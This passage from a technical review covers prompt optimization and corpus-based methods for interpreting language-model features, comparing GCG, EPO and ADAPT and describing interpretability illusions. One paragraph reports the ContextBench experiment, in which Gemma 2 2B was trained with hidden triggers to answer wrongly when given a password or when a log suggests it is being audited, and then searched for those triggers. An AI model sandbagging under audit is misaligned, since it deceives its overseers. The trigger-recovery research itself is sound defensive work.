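The starting prompt matters too. Starting from text generated by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons. The researchers had picked these two starting prompts because they did best and worst in an earlier experiment, so it isn't certain that natural text caused the difference. *Prompts have evil twins* reports a larger effect on the related task of finding a prompt that makes a model respond as it would to a given instruction. GCG got closer on 90 of 100 instructions when it started from GPT-4's guess at the instruction instead of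 arbitrary tokens.

### When two tokens have to change together

Any method that swaps one token at a time can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though a better prompt exists. Thompson and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when an important word consists of two tokens.

Suppose a latent responds to "zebra", which the vocabulary splits into "zeb" and "ra", and the current prompt is "a black horse". The score is the activation minus the cross-entropy, as in EPO with $\lambda = 1$:

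| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a black horse | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| a zeb horse | 1.5 | 7.0 | −5.5 |
| a blackra | 0.0 | 6.5 | −6.5 |
| a zebra | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Either swap alone lowers the score, so a search that keeps only the best candidates will discard both intermediate prompts and never reach "a zebra". Better gradients wouldn't solve this, because a gradient estimates the effect of each swap separately. Even if both estimates were exact, their sum would predict a change of −2.5 − 3.5 = −6, while the true change is +4.5. Testing every pair of swaps is impractical because a 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 165 billion such pairs.

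In this example, the fluency penalty traps the search. Without it, "a zeb horse" would score 1.5 and "a black horse" 1.0, so the search could keep "zeb" and add "ra" in the next round. But if the latent doesn't respond at all to half a word, removing the penalty doesn't help, because the first swap gains nothing.

An experiment in *ContextBench* shows how severe this second problem can be. The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then used EPO and GCG to look for text that made wrong answers more likely. When the password was the single token "flower", EPO recovered it in 5.1 percent of cases and GCG in 2.5 percent. When it was "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", neither method recovered it.

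These searches maximized the model's output scores, but maximizing a feature inside the model can work much better. Another model in the benchmark answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO never found a convincing log by maximizing wrong answers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to detect such logs from the model's activations, and had EPO maximize activation along the direction the classifier had learned. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly every time. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

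### How ADAPT tries to avoid the traps

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT around these failures. It combines a beam search, which explores many prompts, with token swaps, which refine them:

1. Start three separate beam searches from one-token prompts. At each step, extend each of the 30 prompts in a beam with 32 tokens drawn from the model's predictions, adding them at the end or inserting them in the middle. Keep the 30 extended prompts with the best scores.
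2. Take the best ten prompts from any step, and record which of the three searches each came from. These are the groups.
3. In each of 25 rounds, choose at random between two kinds of swap. One draws replacements from the 512 tokens with the best gradient entries at a position, and the other from the model's predictions.
4. Make 32 candidates from each prompt and run the model on all of them.
5. Keep two places for the best prompts of each group. Give the other four places to the candidates that improved most on their own group's previous best.

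A beam can help with words like "zebra" because it keeps 30 prompts instead of one. A prompt ending in "zeb" can stay in the beam without having the best score, and the model is then likely to predict "ra" next.

The separate groups address a weakness of EPO, whose population soon consists of small variations on one prompt. In ADAPT, a strong prompt in one group can't eliminate the other groups, and no group can take more than twice its share of the four open places. ADAPT opens 14 places instead of four when the next round will use the model's predictions, which need no backward pass.

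ADAPT also delays the fluency penalty. In round $t$, a prompt $x$ with cross-entropy $H(x)$ gets the score

$$f(x) - \lambda_t \max\big(0,\ H(x) - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold below which text incurs no penalty, $s$ controls how suddenly the penalty rises, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which it reaches half its maximum. The maximum weight in the experiments was 3. As an illustration, take $s = 0.5$ and a midpoint at round 15. A prompt with a cross-entropy 2 above the threshold then loses 0.04 in round 5, 3 in round 15 and almost 6 in round 25. The search can therefore pass through strange text early on, when the penalty might otherwise trap it.

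Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They selected latents that varied in how often they were active, how many different tokens activated them, and how concentrated their activation was within a passage. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the latents, than EPO on 78.6 percent, and than the beam search BEAST on 84.0 percent.

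They also counted a search as successful if its prompt would rank among the top five of 15 corpus examples. There were few latents on which only GCG succeeded and many on which only ADAPT did. GCG did best in early layers and BEAST in late ones, so it makes sense that combining them would be more consistent across layers.

ADAPT's three beam searches test up to 2,880 candidates per step, so it probably tested more prompts than GCG, which tested 9,600 per latent. The number of candidates can't fully explain the results, since BEAST tested about 41,000 and did much worse. The researchers didn't remove ADAPT's components one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them matter most. GCG still found the better prompt on almost 30% of latents, so someone interested in one particular latent has good reason to run both.

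### The dispute over fluency

Researchers disagree about whether the search should penalize unnatural text. Thompson and colleagues built EPO around this penalty because a search without it returns gibberish. *ContextBench* gives four more reasons to want fluent text: it is more likely to occur when people use the model, harder for others to detect, more revealing of how the model works, and more likely to represent a general pattern.

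Cardoso and colleagues argue that much of this reasoning comes from research on adversarial prompts, where fluent text helps get past filters that block improbable text. Nobody filters the prompts used to study a latent. They also argue that an attacker can get a harmful answer from a model in many ways, some accidental, while a search that maximizes a latent targets a specific change inside the model.

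That left two possible benefits to test. The first was that a fluency penalty might keep the search from getting stuck in gibberish with low activation. They added the penalty to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 and ran it on the 50 difficult latents. Higher weights led to lower activations, the opposite of what this idea predicts. This result isn't evidence against ADAPT's own penalty, which barely applies in the early rounds.

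The second possible benefit of the penalty was making prompts easier to interpret. The three raters who used the five-point scale described earlier judged prompts for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw one prompt from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order. Among the plain GCG prompts, ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Those that activated a latent more strongly than its best corpus example were overwhelmingly interpretable, even without a fluency constraint. Adding the penalty did not significantly change the ratings.

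This is good evidence that gibberish often contains a recognizable pattern and that low activation is a bigger problem than bad grammar. It is weaker evidence that fluency has no value, partly because the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top corpus examples before judging the prompts. A magnet theme in a jumble of tokens is much easier to recognize for a rater who already knows the latent responds to magnets. Someone interpreting an unknown latent wouldn't have that help, and the extra effort of reading gibberish might matter more.

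A penalty weight of 1 may also have been too small to change the text much. Activations in later layers of Gemma 2 2B are typically much higher than in earlier ones, and most of the rated latents came from later layers. If a latent's activation is 50, lowering the cross-entropy by 5 improves the objective by only a tenth of that amount. Thompson and colleagues chose EPO's weights for activations on about the same scale as cross-entropy and warn that other targets need different settings. The raters did not see prompts made with the higher weights, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger penalty would have made the text more readable with some loss of activation.

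ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than those from either version of GCG. ADAPT applies a fluency penalty late in the search and draws many of its tokens from the model's predictions, so its advantage could come from higher activation, more natural text, or both.

*Prompts have evil twins* tested two ways of making optimized prompts more readable, both starting from GPT-4's guess. The first added a fluency penalty. The prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but for 70 of the 100 instructions, GCG came closer to the original instruction's effect without the penalty. The second removed every token that didn't appear in a collection of English text, about 15,000 of the model's 32,000. This reduced the number of special characters, with no significant change in how well the prompts worked. For a latent that responds to English words, limiting the vocabulary may therefore give cleaner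 prompts with less loss of effectiveness than a fluency penalty, but it would be a bad choice for a latent that responds to code or other languages.

Fluency also matters for judging whether a feature will be active on text that people actually write, which the ratings don't measure. A readable prompt with moderate activation is better evidence of that than gibberish with record activation. Someone who only wants to know which tokens increase the feature's activation has less reason to require fluency.

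### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

The dispute over fluency is part of the reason why GCG beat EPO on 63.2 percent of latents in the experiments with ADAPT, but on only 6.3 percent in *ContextBench*. The two comparisons also differed in other ways:

| | ADAPT experiments | *ContextBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 486 | 102 |
| Prompts that count | All | Cross-entropy of 3 to 9 |
| GCG prompts per latent | 6, independent | 3, independent |
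| EPO prompts per latent | 6 in one population | 8 in each of 3 populations |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| Prompt length | 10 tokens (8 to 15 for EPO) | 36 tokens |
| Activation measured at | Last token | Most active token |

The fluency range clearly hurt GCG, since only 124 of its 306 prompts in *ContextBench* fell inside it. The percentages fit 73 wins for EPO, 5 for GCG and one tie among 79 latents. This suggests that the benchmark compared the two methods only on latents where both had an acceptable prompt, and that GCG lost most of the comparisons even there.

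However, the range can't be the whole explanation. With every prompt included, EPO's average activation was still 3.33 times that of the best corpus example, compared with 2.18 times for GCG, even though EPO's average includes the weaker, more fluent prompts it is designed to keep.

Differences in computation probably explain the rest. *ContextBench* treated GCG as EPO with a population of one. If each prompt produced the same number of candidates in both methods, EPO tested eight times as many as GCG. In the experiments with ADAPT, both methods tested the same number. So the 63.2 percent is a fairer comparison of raw activation for the same amount of computation, while the 6.3 percent indicates which method gives stronger prompts that are not too improbable. Neither number shows that one method is better in general.

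### Unreadable prompts that carry meaning

If gibberish affected a model arbitrarily, a strange prompt would reveal little about a feature, even when raters saw a pattern in it. Several groups have studied how gibberish affects models, using prompts optimized to produce a given response rather than a given activation.

*Prompts have evil twins* took ordinary instructions and used GCG to find other prompts with the same effect. To measure the difference between an instruction $p^*$ and a new prompt $p$, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of the model's responses $d$ to the original instruction:

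$$d_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\ln P(d \mid p^*) - \ln P(d \mid p)\big]$$

The divergence is zero if each response is as likely under one prompt as under the other. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. GCG produced a garbled string containing "of stars efect", which had a divergence of only 4.4, so its effect on the model's responses was closer to that of the original prompt.

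Many of these prompts also worked on other models. The researchers optimized 100 of them on Vicuna, an open chat model, and then gave them to other models. GPT-4 judged that Google's Gemini Pro faithfully answered the original instruction in 75 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in 36.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether unreadable text can convey facts. They had GPT-3.5 write short passages about things that don't exist, so that the answers couldn't be in any model's training data. They then shuffled the words, added special characters, and optimized the result until two models could translate it back. Five other models answered 80 percent of questions correctly from the unreadable versions, compared with 98 percent from the originals and 54 percent from text that was only shuffled. On simple math problems, they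 scored 54 percent with the unreadable versions, 88 percent with the originals and 27 percent with the shuffled text. The unreadable text kept many of the original keywords, but its advantage over the shuffled text shows that the optimization added information other models could use.

### Which tokens do the work

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used GCG to make 208 such prompts of ten tokens, each of which led Pythia-6.9B to continue with a particular text. Then they deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. They could delete at least one token from 73 percent of the prompts, and those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. The search has to fill a fixed number of positions, so some of its tokens may be padding.

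Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace without changing the continuation. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was the most important and could almost never be replaced. It usually led naturally into the text that followed, even when the rest of the prompt was nonsense.

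People could partly tell these tokens apart. The four researchers marked the tokens that looked important to them. Those tokens had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. As in the ratings of GCG's prompts, the researchers already knew what the prompt was supposed to produce.

Much of this also holds for ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61 percent of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the model's continuation. So optimized gibberish seems to rely on the way a model handles any text, in which a few tokens matter far more than the others.

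The same deletion procedure would be useful for feature visualization. Someone with an unreadable prompt could remove every token that hardly affects the feature's activation and interpret what remains. This would take at most 78 short forward passes for a 12-token prompt, far fewer than the thousands the search has already used.

The evidence on fillers is mixed. When *Prompts have evil twins* replaced single tokens with a special "unknown" token, the effects of optimized prompts changed more than those of natural prompts, and few tokens in the optimized prompts were irrelevant. But its test counts small changes in the probabilities of many responses, while the other study's test counts only a change in the most likely continuation. The "unknown" token may also disturb a model more than an ordinary word does. Neither study measured whether a feature's activation changes, which is the relevant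 test for feature visualization.

### What happens inside the model

Two prompts can produce the same response through different internal processing, which matters more for studying features than for studying outputs. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found deep differences, at every stage, in how language models process machine-generated and human-written prompts. It suggests that the models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text.

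Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small one they trained on children's stories. They compared natural prompts with optimized prompts that had nearly the same effect. The optimized prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data. The researchers suggest these tokens may give a stronger signal during the search because the model has had less training on them. One token in each prompt usually had far more influence than the others, and it was often a punctuation mark.

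They then trained simple classifiers on the last token's activations to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The classifiers were highly accurate, even when they used only a few entries of the activation vector. Classifiers trained the same way to tell one set of natural prompts from another performed close to chance.

To see where the difference arises, Melamed and colleagues converted each layer's activations into next-token predictions and compared them for each pair of prompts. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle ones, and converged sharply in the last few. In models without that training, the predictions tended to differ from the early layers on, but also converged at the end.

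They expected the optimized prompts to depend heavily on the activations that set them apart. But setting those activations to zero affected both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. This counts against a strong version of the separate-pathway idea, in which gibberish works only through parts of the model that ordinary text doesn't need.

These findings suggest more caution about features in the middle layers. If gibberish and its readable equivalent produce different activations there, a prompt can activate a middle-layer feature strongly without resembling the text that normally does so. None of these studies optimized prompts for neurons or SAE latents, so it is unclear how often this happens. A simple check is to put the suspected trigger into an ordinary sentence. If an unreadable prompt contains "magnet" and the latent is also active on "She stuck the note to the fridge with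 a magnet", the gibberish was a useful clue. If the latent stays inactive, the prompt may have activated it for another reason.

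## Collecting the corpus text that activates a feature most

The usual way to interpret a feature of a language model is to find the sentences in a corpus that activate it most and describe what they have in common. A corpus contains millions of ordinary sentences, so researchers don't have to put suspected triggers into sentences and test them one at a time.

### From corpus to description

Most versions of this procedure follow the same steps. The settings below are those that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used for SAE latents:

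1. Run the model on a corpus. They used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256 tokens.
2. At every token, run the autoencoder on the model's activations and store the latents that are active, along with their activations.
3. For each latent, select 40 of the passages in which it is active.
4. Cut each passage to 32 tokens and mark the tokens on which the latent is active.
5. Give the results to a language model and ask for a short description. They used Llama 3.1 70B.

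Sparsity keeps the second step manageable because fewer than 60 latents were active at any token, so 10 million tokens produce at most 600 million numbers to store. Storing all 131,072 latents at every token would take 1.3 trillion. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so a program can instead keep a running list of each neuron's top passages and discard the rest.

Web text repeats the same notices and boilerplate many times, so without filtering, copies of one sentence could fill a feature's whole list of top examples. Bricken and colleagues removed repeated examples and took only ten tokens from any one passage for their displays.

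EleutherAI, the research group that developed the pipeline, puts double angle brackets around the active tokens to show the reader where to look. In one of its examples, the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which are easy to recognize as idioms. Earlier prompts listed every token on its own line with its activation beside it, which takes more space and is harder to read as text.

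### Which text to search

Rarer features require searching more text. Bricken and colleagues' latents were typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, a latent at the rare end is active on about ten, too few for 40 examples.

The type of text and the length of the passages also matter. Paulo and colleagues counted how many of the 131,072 latents in each layer's autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B were active on different samples:

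| Corpus | Passage length | Never active | Active 200 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 5% | not given |
| The Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |

The Pile resembles the autoencoder's training data more closely than RedPajama-v2 does, which probably explains the last row. Longer passages may help because some latents respond only to things that take many words to establish, such as a document's subject. In a smaller autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, only around 10 percent fell below 200 on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger autoencoder learned more latents specific to its own dataset.

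A lack of examples doesn't always mean the corpus is too small. Of the 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were never active in 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of the very rare latents made sense to a reader, and they seem to be a by-product of training the autoencoder. The choice of corpus matters less for latents with enough examples. Paulo and colleagues got descriptions of similar quality whether or not the examples came from the autoencoder's training data.

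### How much of each passage to show

The model reads the whole passage, but the person or model describing the feature sees only a window cut from it. Bricken and colleagues displayed four tokens on each side of the active one. A short window leaves room for more examples and takes less compute to process, but it may omit the text that caused the activation. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token windows to fail for latents that depend on longer stretches of text. Small changes to the window made little difference to their scores, though an average over hundreds of latents could hide a few that need much more context.

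For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) watched five doctoral students use their tool for inspecting latents. The students often asked to see the full text because the snippet didn't show enough to identify the concept. They could paste a snippet into a test box, but its activation didn't necessarily match the original activation, which tokens outside the snippet had influenced.

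Trimming addresses this by running the model again on the shortened text. The program deletes tokens from a passage $x$ to get a shorter version $p(x)$, and accepts it only if

$$f(p(x)) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} f(x)$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 8 on a report of a football match. If deleting the first 20 tokens lowers the activation only to 7, they can be removed. If deleting "penalty" then lowers it to 2, that word has to stay. A window cut for display without these tests may leave out text that the activation depends on, or include text that barely affects it.

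Shu and colleagues report that trimming gives higher recall but lower precision than using whole passages. It helps find more of the text that activates the feature, but also lets in more text that doesn't. This is probably because trimming removes incidental details that would have made the description too narrow, along with some context that the feature depends on. At a threshold of one half, the program can delete context that accounts for up to half of the activation.

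### How much of the range to show

Selecting only the strongest passages leaves out most of what activates a feature and tends to make the pattern look cleaner than it is. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 49 examples when they had it describe their latents: ten from the top of the activation range, two from each of twelve lower intervals, five random passages, and ten in which the top tokens appeared in other contexts. If a latent is active on "the" in text about machine learning, the last group shows "the" in other kinds of text, so a description that mentions only the word would be visibly wrong.

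The two common ways to divide the activation range give very different samples. Suppose a latent has a maximum activation of 10 and is active in 1,000 passages, with activations below 2 in 900 of them. Drawing 40 examples evenly from five intervals of equal width would take 8 from below 2. Drawing them evenly from deciles, which each contain a tenth of the passages, would take 36 from below 2, about the same as random sampling.

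Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of selecting passages on more than 500 latents. Descriptions based only on the top passages were concise and specific but missed much of the weaker activity. Descriptions based on random samples covered more of the range but sometimes captured the strongest examples less well. Sampling by decile could make a description too broad to mean much. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word 'stop'" is too broad a description and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

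The best mix therefore depends on what the description is for. The top passages are enough for recognizing a feature's strong activations, but a sample from the whole range works better for predicting whether the feature will be active on a new text. Paulo and colleagues found that such a sample gave higher average scores.

Other choices matter less. More examples raised the scores slightly. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't significantly improve the descriptions, and EleutherAI found that it sometimes made them vaguer.

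For some features, no selection of passages reveals a pattern. EleutherAI describes a latent in a small Pythia model that activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks. Llama 3 70B identified no pattern among them until its input also included the words that the latent makes more likely, such as "she", "her" and "herself".

### What one pass costs

Dataset search became the standard for language models largely because one pass over the corpus can find the text that most activates every feature in a layer. Optimizing a prompt by token search takes about 80 seconds per latent on Gemma 2 2B, so covering all 16,384 latents in one layer would take about 15 days on one GPU.

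The difference comes from the number of tokens each method processes. In Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, GCG tested 9,600 prompts of ten tokens for each latent, or 96,000 tokens. For 16,384 latents, that is about 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 10 million for Paulo and colleagues' corpus. By this rough count, which ignores the backward passes, the two methods take about the same compute for 100 latents, or for about 1,000 if the corpus has 100 million tokens.

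Writing a description of each feature takes some time and money, but much less than optimizing a prompt for it. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per description with Llama 3 70B on one GPU, which is 14 hours for 16,384 latents. Paulo and colleagues put the price at $200 per million. Someone would have to interpret the optimized prompts too, so optimization doesn't avoid this work.

### When optimization is worth the time

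For a handful of features, a few minutes of optimization can be faster than a pass over a large corpus. This matters mainly for features that nobody has cataloged, such as a direction that a researcher has just computed, because for many open models the passages that activate features most are already online.

Rare triggers are less clear-cut. Even on the Pile, about 1,300 of the latents in a typical Gemma 2 9B layer were never active, so dataset search finds no examples for them. A token search on all of them would take 29 hours at 80 seconds each, and longer in practice because the 80-second estimate comes from a smaller model. But the token search also has little to guide it on such latents. Optimization is more likely to work for unusual variants of a known trigger, such as the misspelling "exmaple", because it can start from text that already activates the feature.

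The case for optimization is stronger when the target combines several features. Suppose two latents are independent and each is active in one passage in a thousand. Both are then active in one passage in a million, but a corpus of 10 million tokens has only about 39,000 passages of 256 tokens. It would probably contain no example, whereas a token search can try to build one, as ADAPT did with "Stark magnet".

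### From GPT-2 neurons to public catalogs

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write descriptions automatically. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. They then scored the explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it alone. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

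Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

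GPT-4 was part of the problem, since people wrote better explanations. But no short description fits a polysemantic neuron. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues applied a similar procedure to SAE latents. One of the researchers also rated 162 latents and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't even form a hypothesis. Claude's descriptions also predicted activations better for latents than for neurons.

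Bricken and colleagues also published a page for each latent, showing the passages that activate it most, samples from lower activation intervals and the words it promotes. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source tool, began as a way to reproduce those pages for other models.

Neuronpedia now hosts pages of this kind for many models. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), it started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It began with an online game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The game closed in early 2024, when the site's focus shifted to supporting researchers. By March 2025, the site held more than 60 million latents and other features from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. In 2026, it also lists 8.6 million neurons from 10 models, and its home page includes latents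 from recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

On a typical Neuronpedia page, GPT-4o mini describes a GPT-2 Small latent as "occurrences of the name 'Neil'". The examples come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3 million tokens in total. Other latents are harder to label. The top texts for one Gemma 4 latent concerned medical research, a zip archive, a shooting event and a person's name, and the model describing it could suggest little more than linguistic structures or naming conventions.

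Automated description soon became much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Later pipelines work in much the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) showed GPT-4.1 the top 40 examples for each of 540 latents. Describing the latents cost $5, and scoring the descriptions cost $45. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues used 5 million tokens of text to interpret latents from diffusion language models. The autoencoders had about 16,000 latents each and were placed at six layers of each model.

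Some newer systems treat the first description as a guess. *SAGE* (2025) uses a language model as an agent that proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them on the model and revises them, partly because a single description often misses one of the patterns in a polysemantic latent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives its agent similar tools for latents of Gemma 2 2B, including one that ranks competing hypotheses. Such agents run new text through the model for each latent, which adds back some of the computation that a single pass over the corpus avoids.

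## How top-activating examples mislead

The obvious pattern in a feature's top passages can depend on which corpus they came from, so it may not be what the feature responds to in general. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this, using "interpretability illusion" to mean a pattern that looks convincing in one corpus but disappears when the top passages come from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same term for a different problem, in activation patching, where researchers replace part of a model's activations and credit the wrong part of the model with the change in its behavior.

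### One neuron in three corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia texts from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 texts from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each sentence, and researchers often use the marker's final vector as a summary of the whole sentence. The neurons in this experiment are the 768 entries of that vector.

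On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of a song, such as one by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who searched only one of these corpora would have found a clear pattern that did not hold in the other two.

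Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences, some contained the top sentences for a random direction, and some contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set:

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
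|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns for neurons and random directions were equally strong, and covered nearly seven of the ten sentences on average. BERT's training doesn't single out random directions, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The samples were small, with five to eight neuron sets from each corpus, and both annotators found a pattern in only half of the neuron sets from the novels.

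### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the sentence's vector.

Suppose each sentence's vector has just two numbers, and the feature's activation is the first. The second is near 5 for all Quora questions and near −5 for all Wikipedia sentences. The top Quora question might be at (3, 5) and the top Wikipedia sentence at (3, −5). Both have an activation of 3, but they are 10 apart, so we have no reason to expect them to be about the same thing.

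Pooling the corpora wouldn't necessarily reveal the conflict. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in one corpus with its top ten in another, the ranges of activation values overlapped 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus outranked all ten from the other, so a top-ten search of the combined corpora would show only the pattern from the higher-ranking corpus.

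Separate regions explain why the pattern changes. The second cause, which explains why there is a pattern at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The top sentences for any direction lie at the edge of the corpus's region, where they are often close to one another and therefore alike. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from this local similarity. But both scores are very low, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern local similarity explains.

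A few odd sentences also appear repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1 percent of the questions filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. This repetition made several neurons seem to respond to nested quotation marks. But leaving out the most distant 10 percent did not remove the illusion.

The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. Each of the six annotators found a different number of patterns, with individual averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

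### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The geometry leads to a distinction between three ways in which a model can represent a concept, such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
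- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

The patterns in neuron 221's top passages change with the corpus, so they can't be global concepts. People who describe a feature from its top passages usually assume they have found one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether BERT has any global concepts by sorting each corpus by a neuron's activation, dividing it into five equal groups, and counting how often a given token appeared in each group. They did this for all 768 neurons and 915 common tokens. A count that rises or falls steadily across the five groups suggests that the neuron's direction is related to the token. In only 2 of the 120 possible orderings of the groups does the count rise or fall throughout, so this would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time.

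Within a single corpus, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-token pairs passed this test. Only 1.9 percent passed in all four corpora, and 1.6 percent also changed in the same direction in all four. If the results were independent across corpora, that last figure would be only about 0.06 percent, given the single-corpus rates. BERT therefore does seem to have some global directions, but most relationships found in one corpus do not hold in all four. The tokens that passed most often were the double quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are", which reveal little about a sentence's subject.

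Even a neuron that encodes a global concept may be hard to recognize from its top sentences. Suppose its direction combines ten concepts, and each sentence in the corpus expresses only one. The top ten sentences might then include one for each concept, with no visible pattern. Real sentences express several concepts at once, so the top ones may also share something unrelated to the neuron.

### The strongest passages and the rest

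A description of a neuron can also fail within a single corpus, because the passages that activate the neuron most strongly can differ from those that activate it weakly. For the "example" neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied, the passages are mainly about examples only when the activation is above 5.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's project. GPT-3.5 wrote phrases that fit each description, and the neurons were active on 64 percent of them. Only half of the phrases that activated a neuron fit its description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia.

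OpenAI's scoring missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description says "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

so the wrong description would get a perfect score 99.5 percent of the time. The paper's own test is strict in another way. It counts any activation above zero, and a neuron can be slightly active on a lot of text that has little to do with its main role.

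SAE latents do better, though their weaker activations are also harder to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this without using descriptions of the latents. They looked at five short passages, four of which activated a latent to a similar degree, and tried to pick out the one that didn't. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Across 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, they were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time when the activations were strongest. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but it stayed well above chance. For the clearest latents, it was above 75 percent even for the weakest activations.

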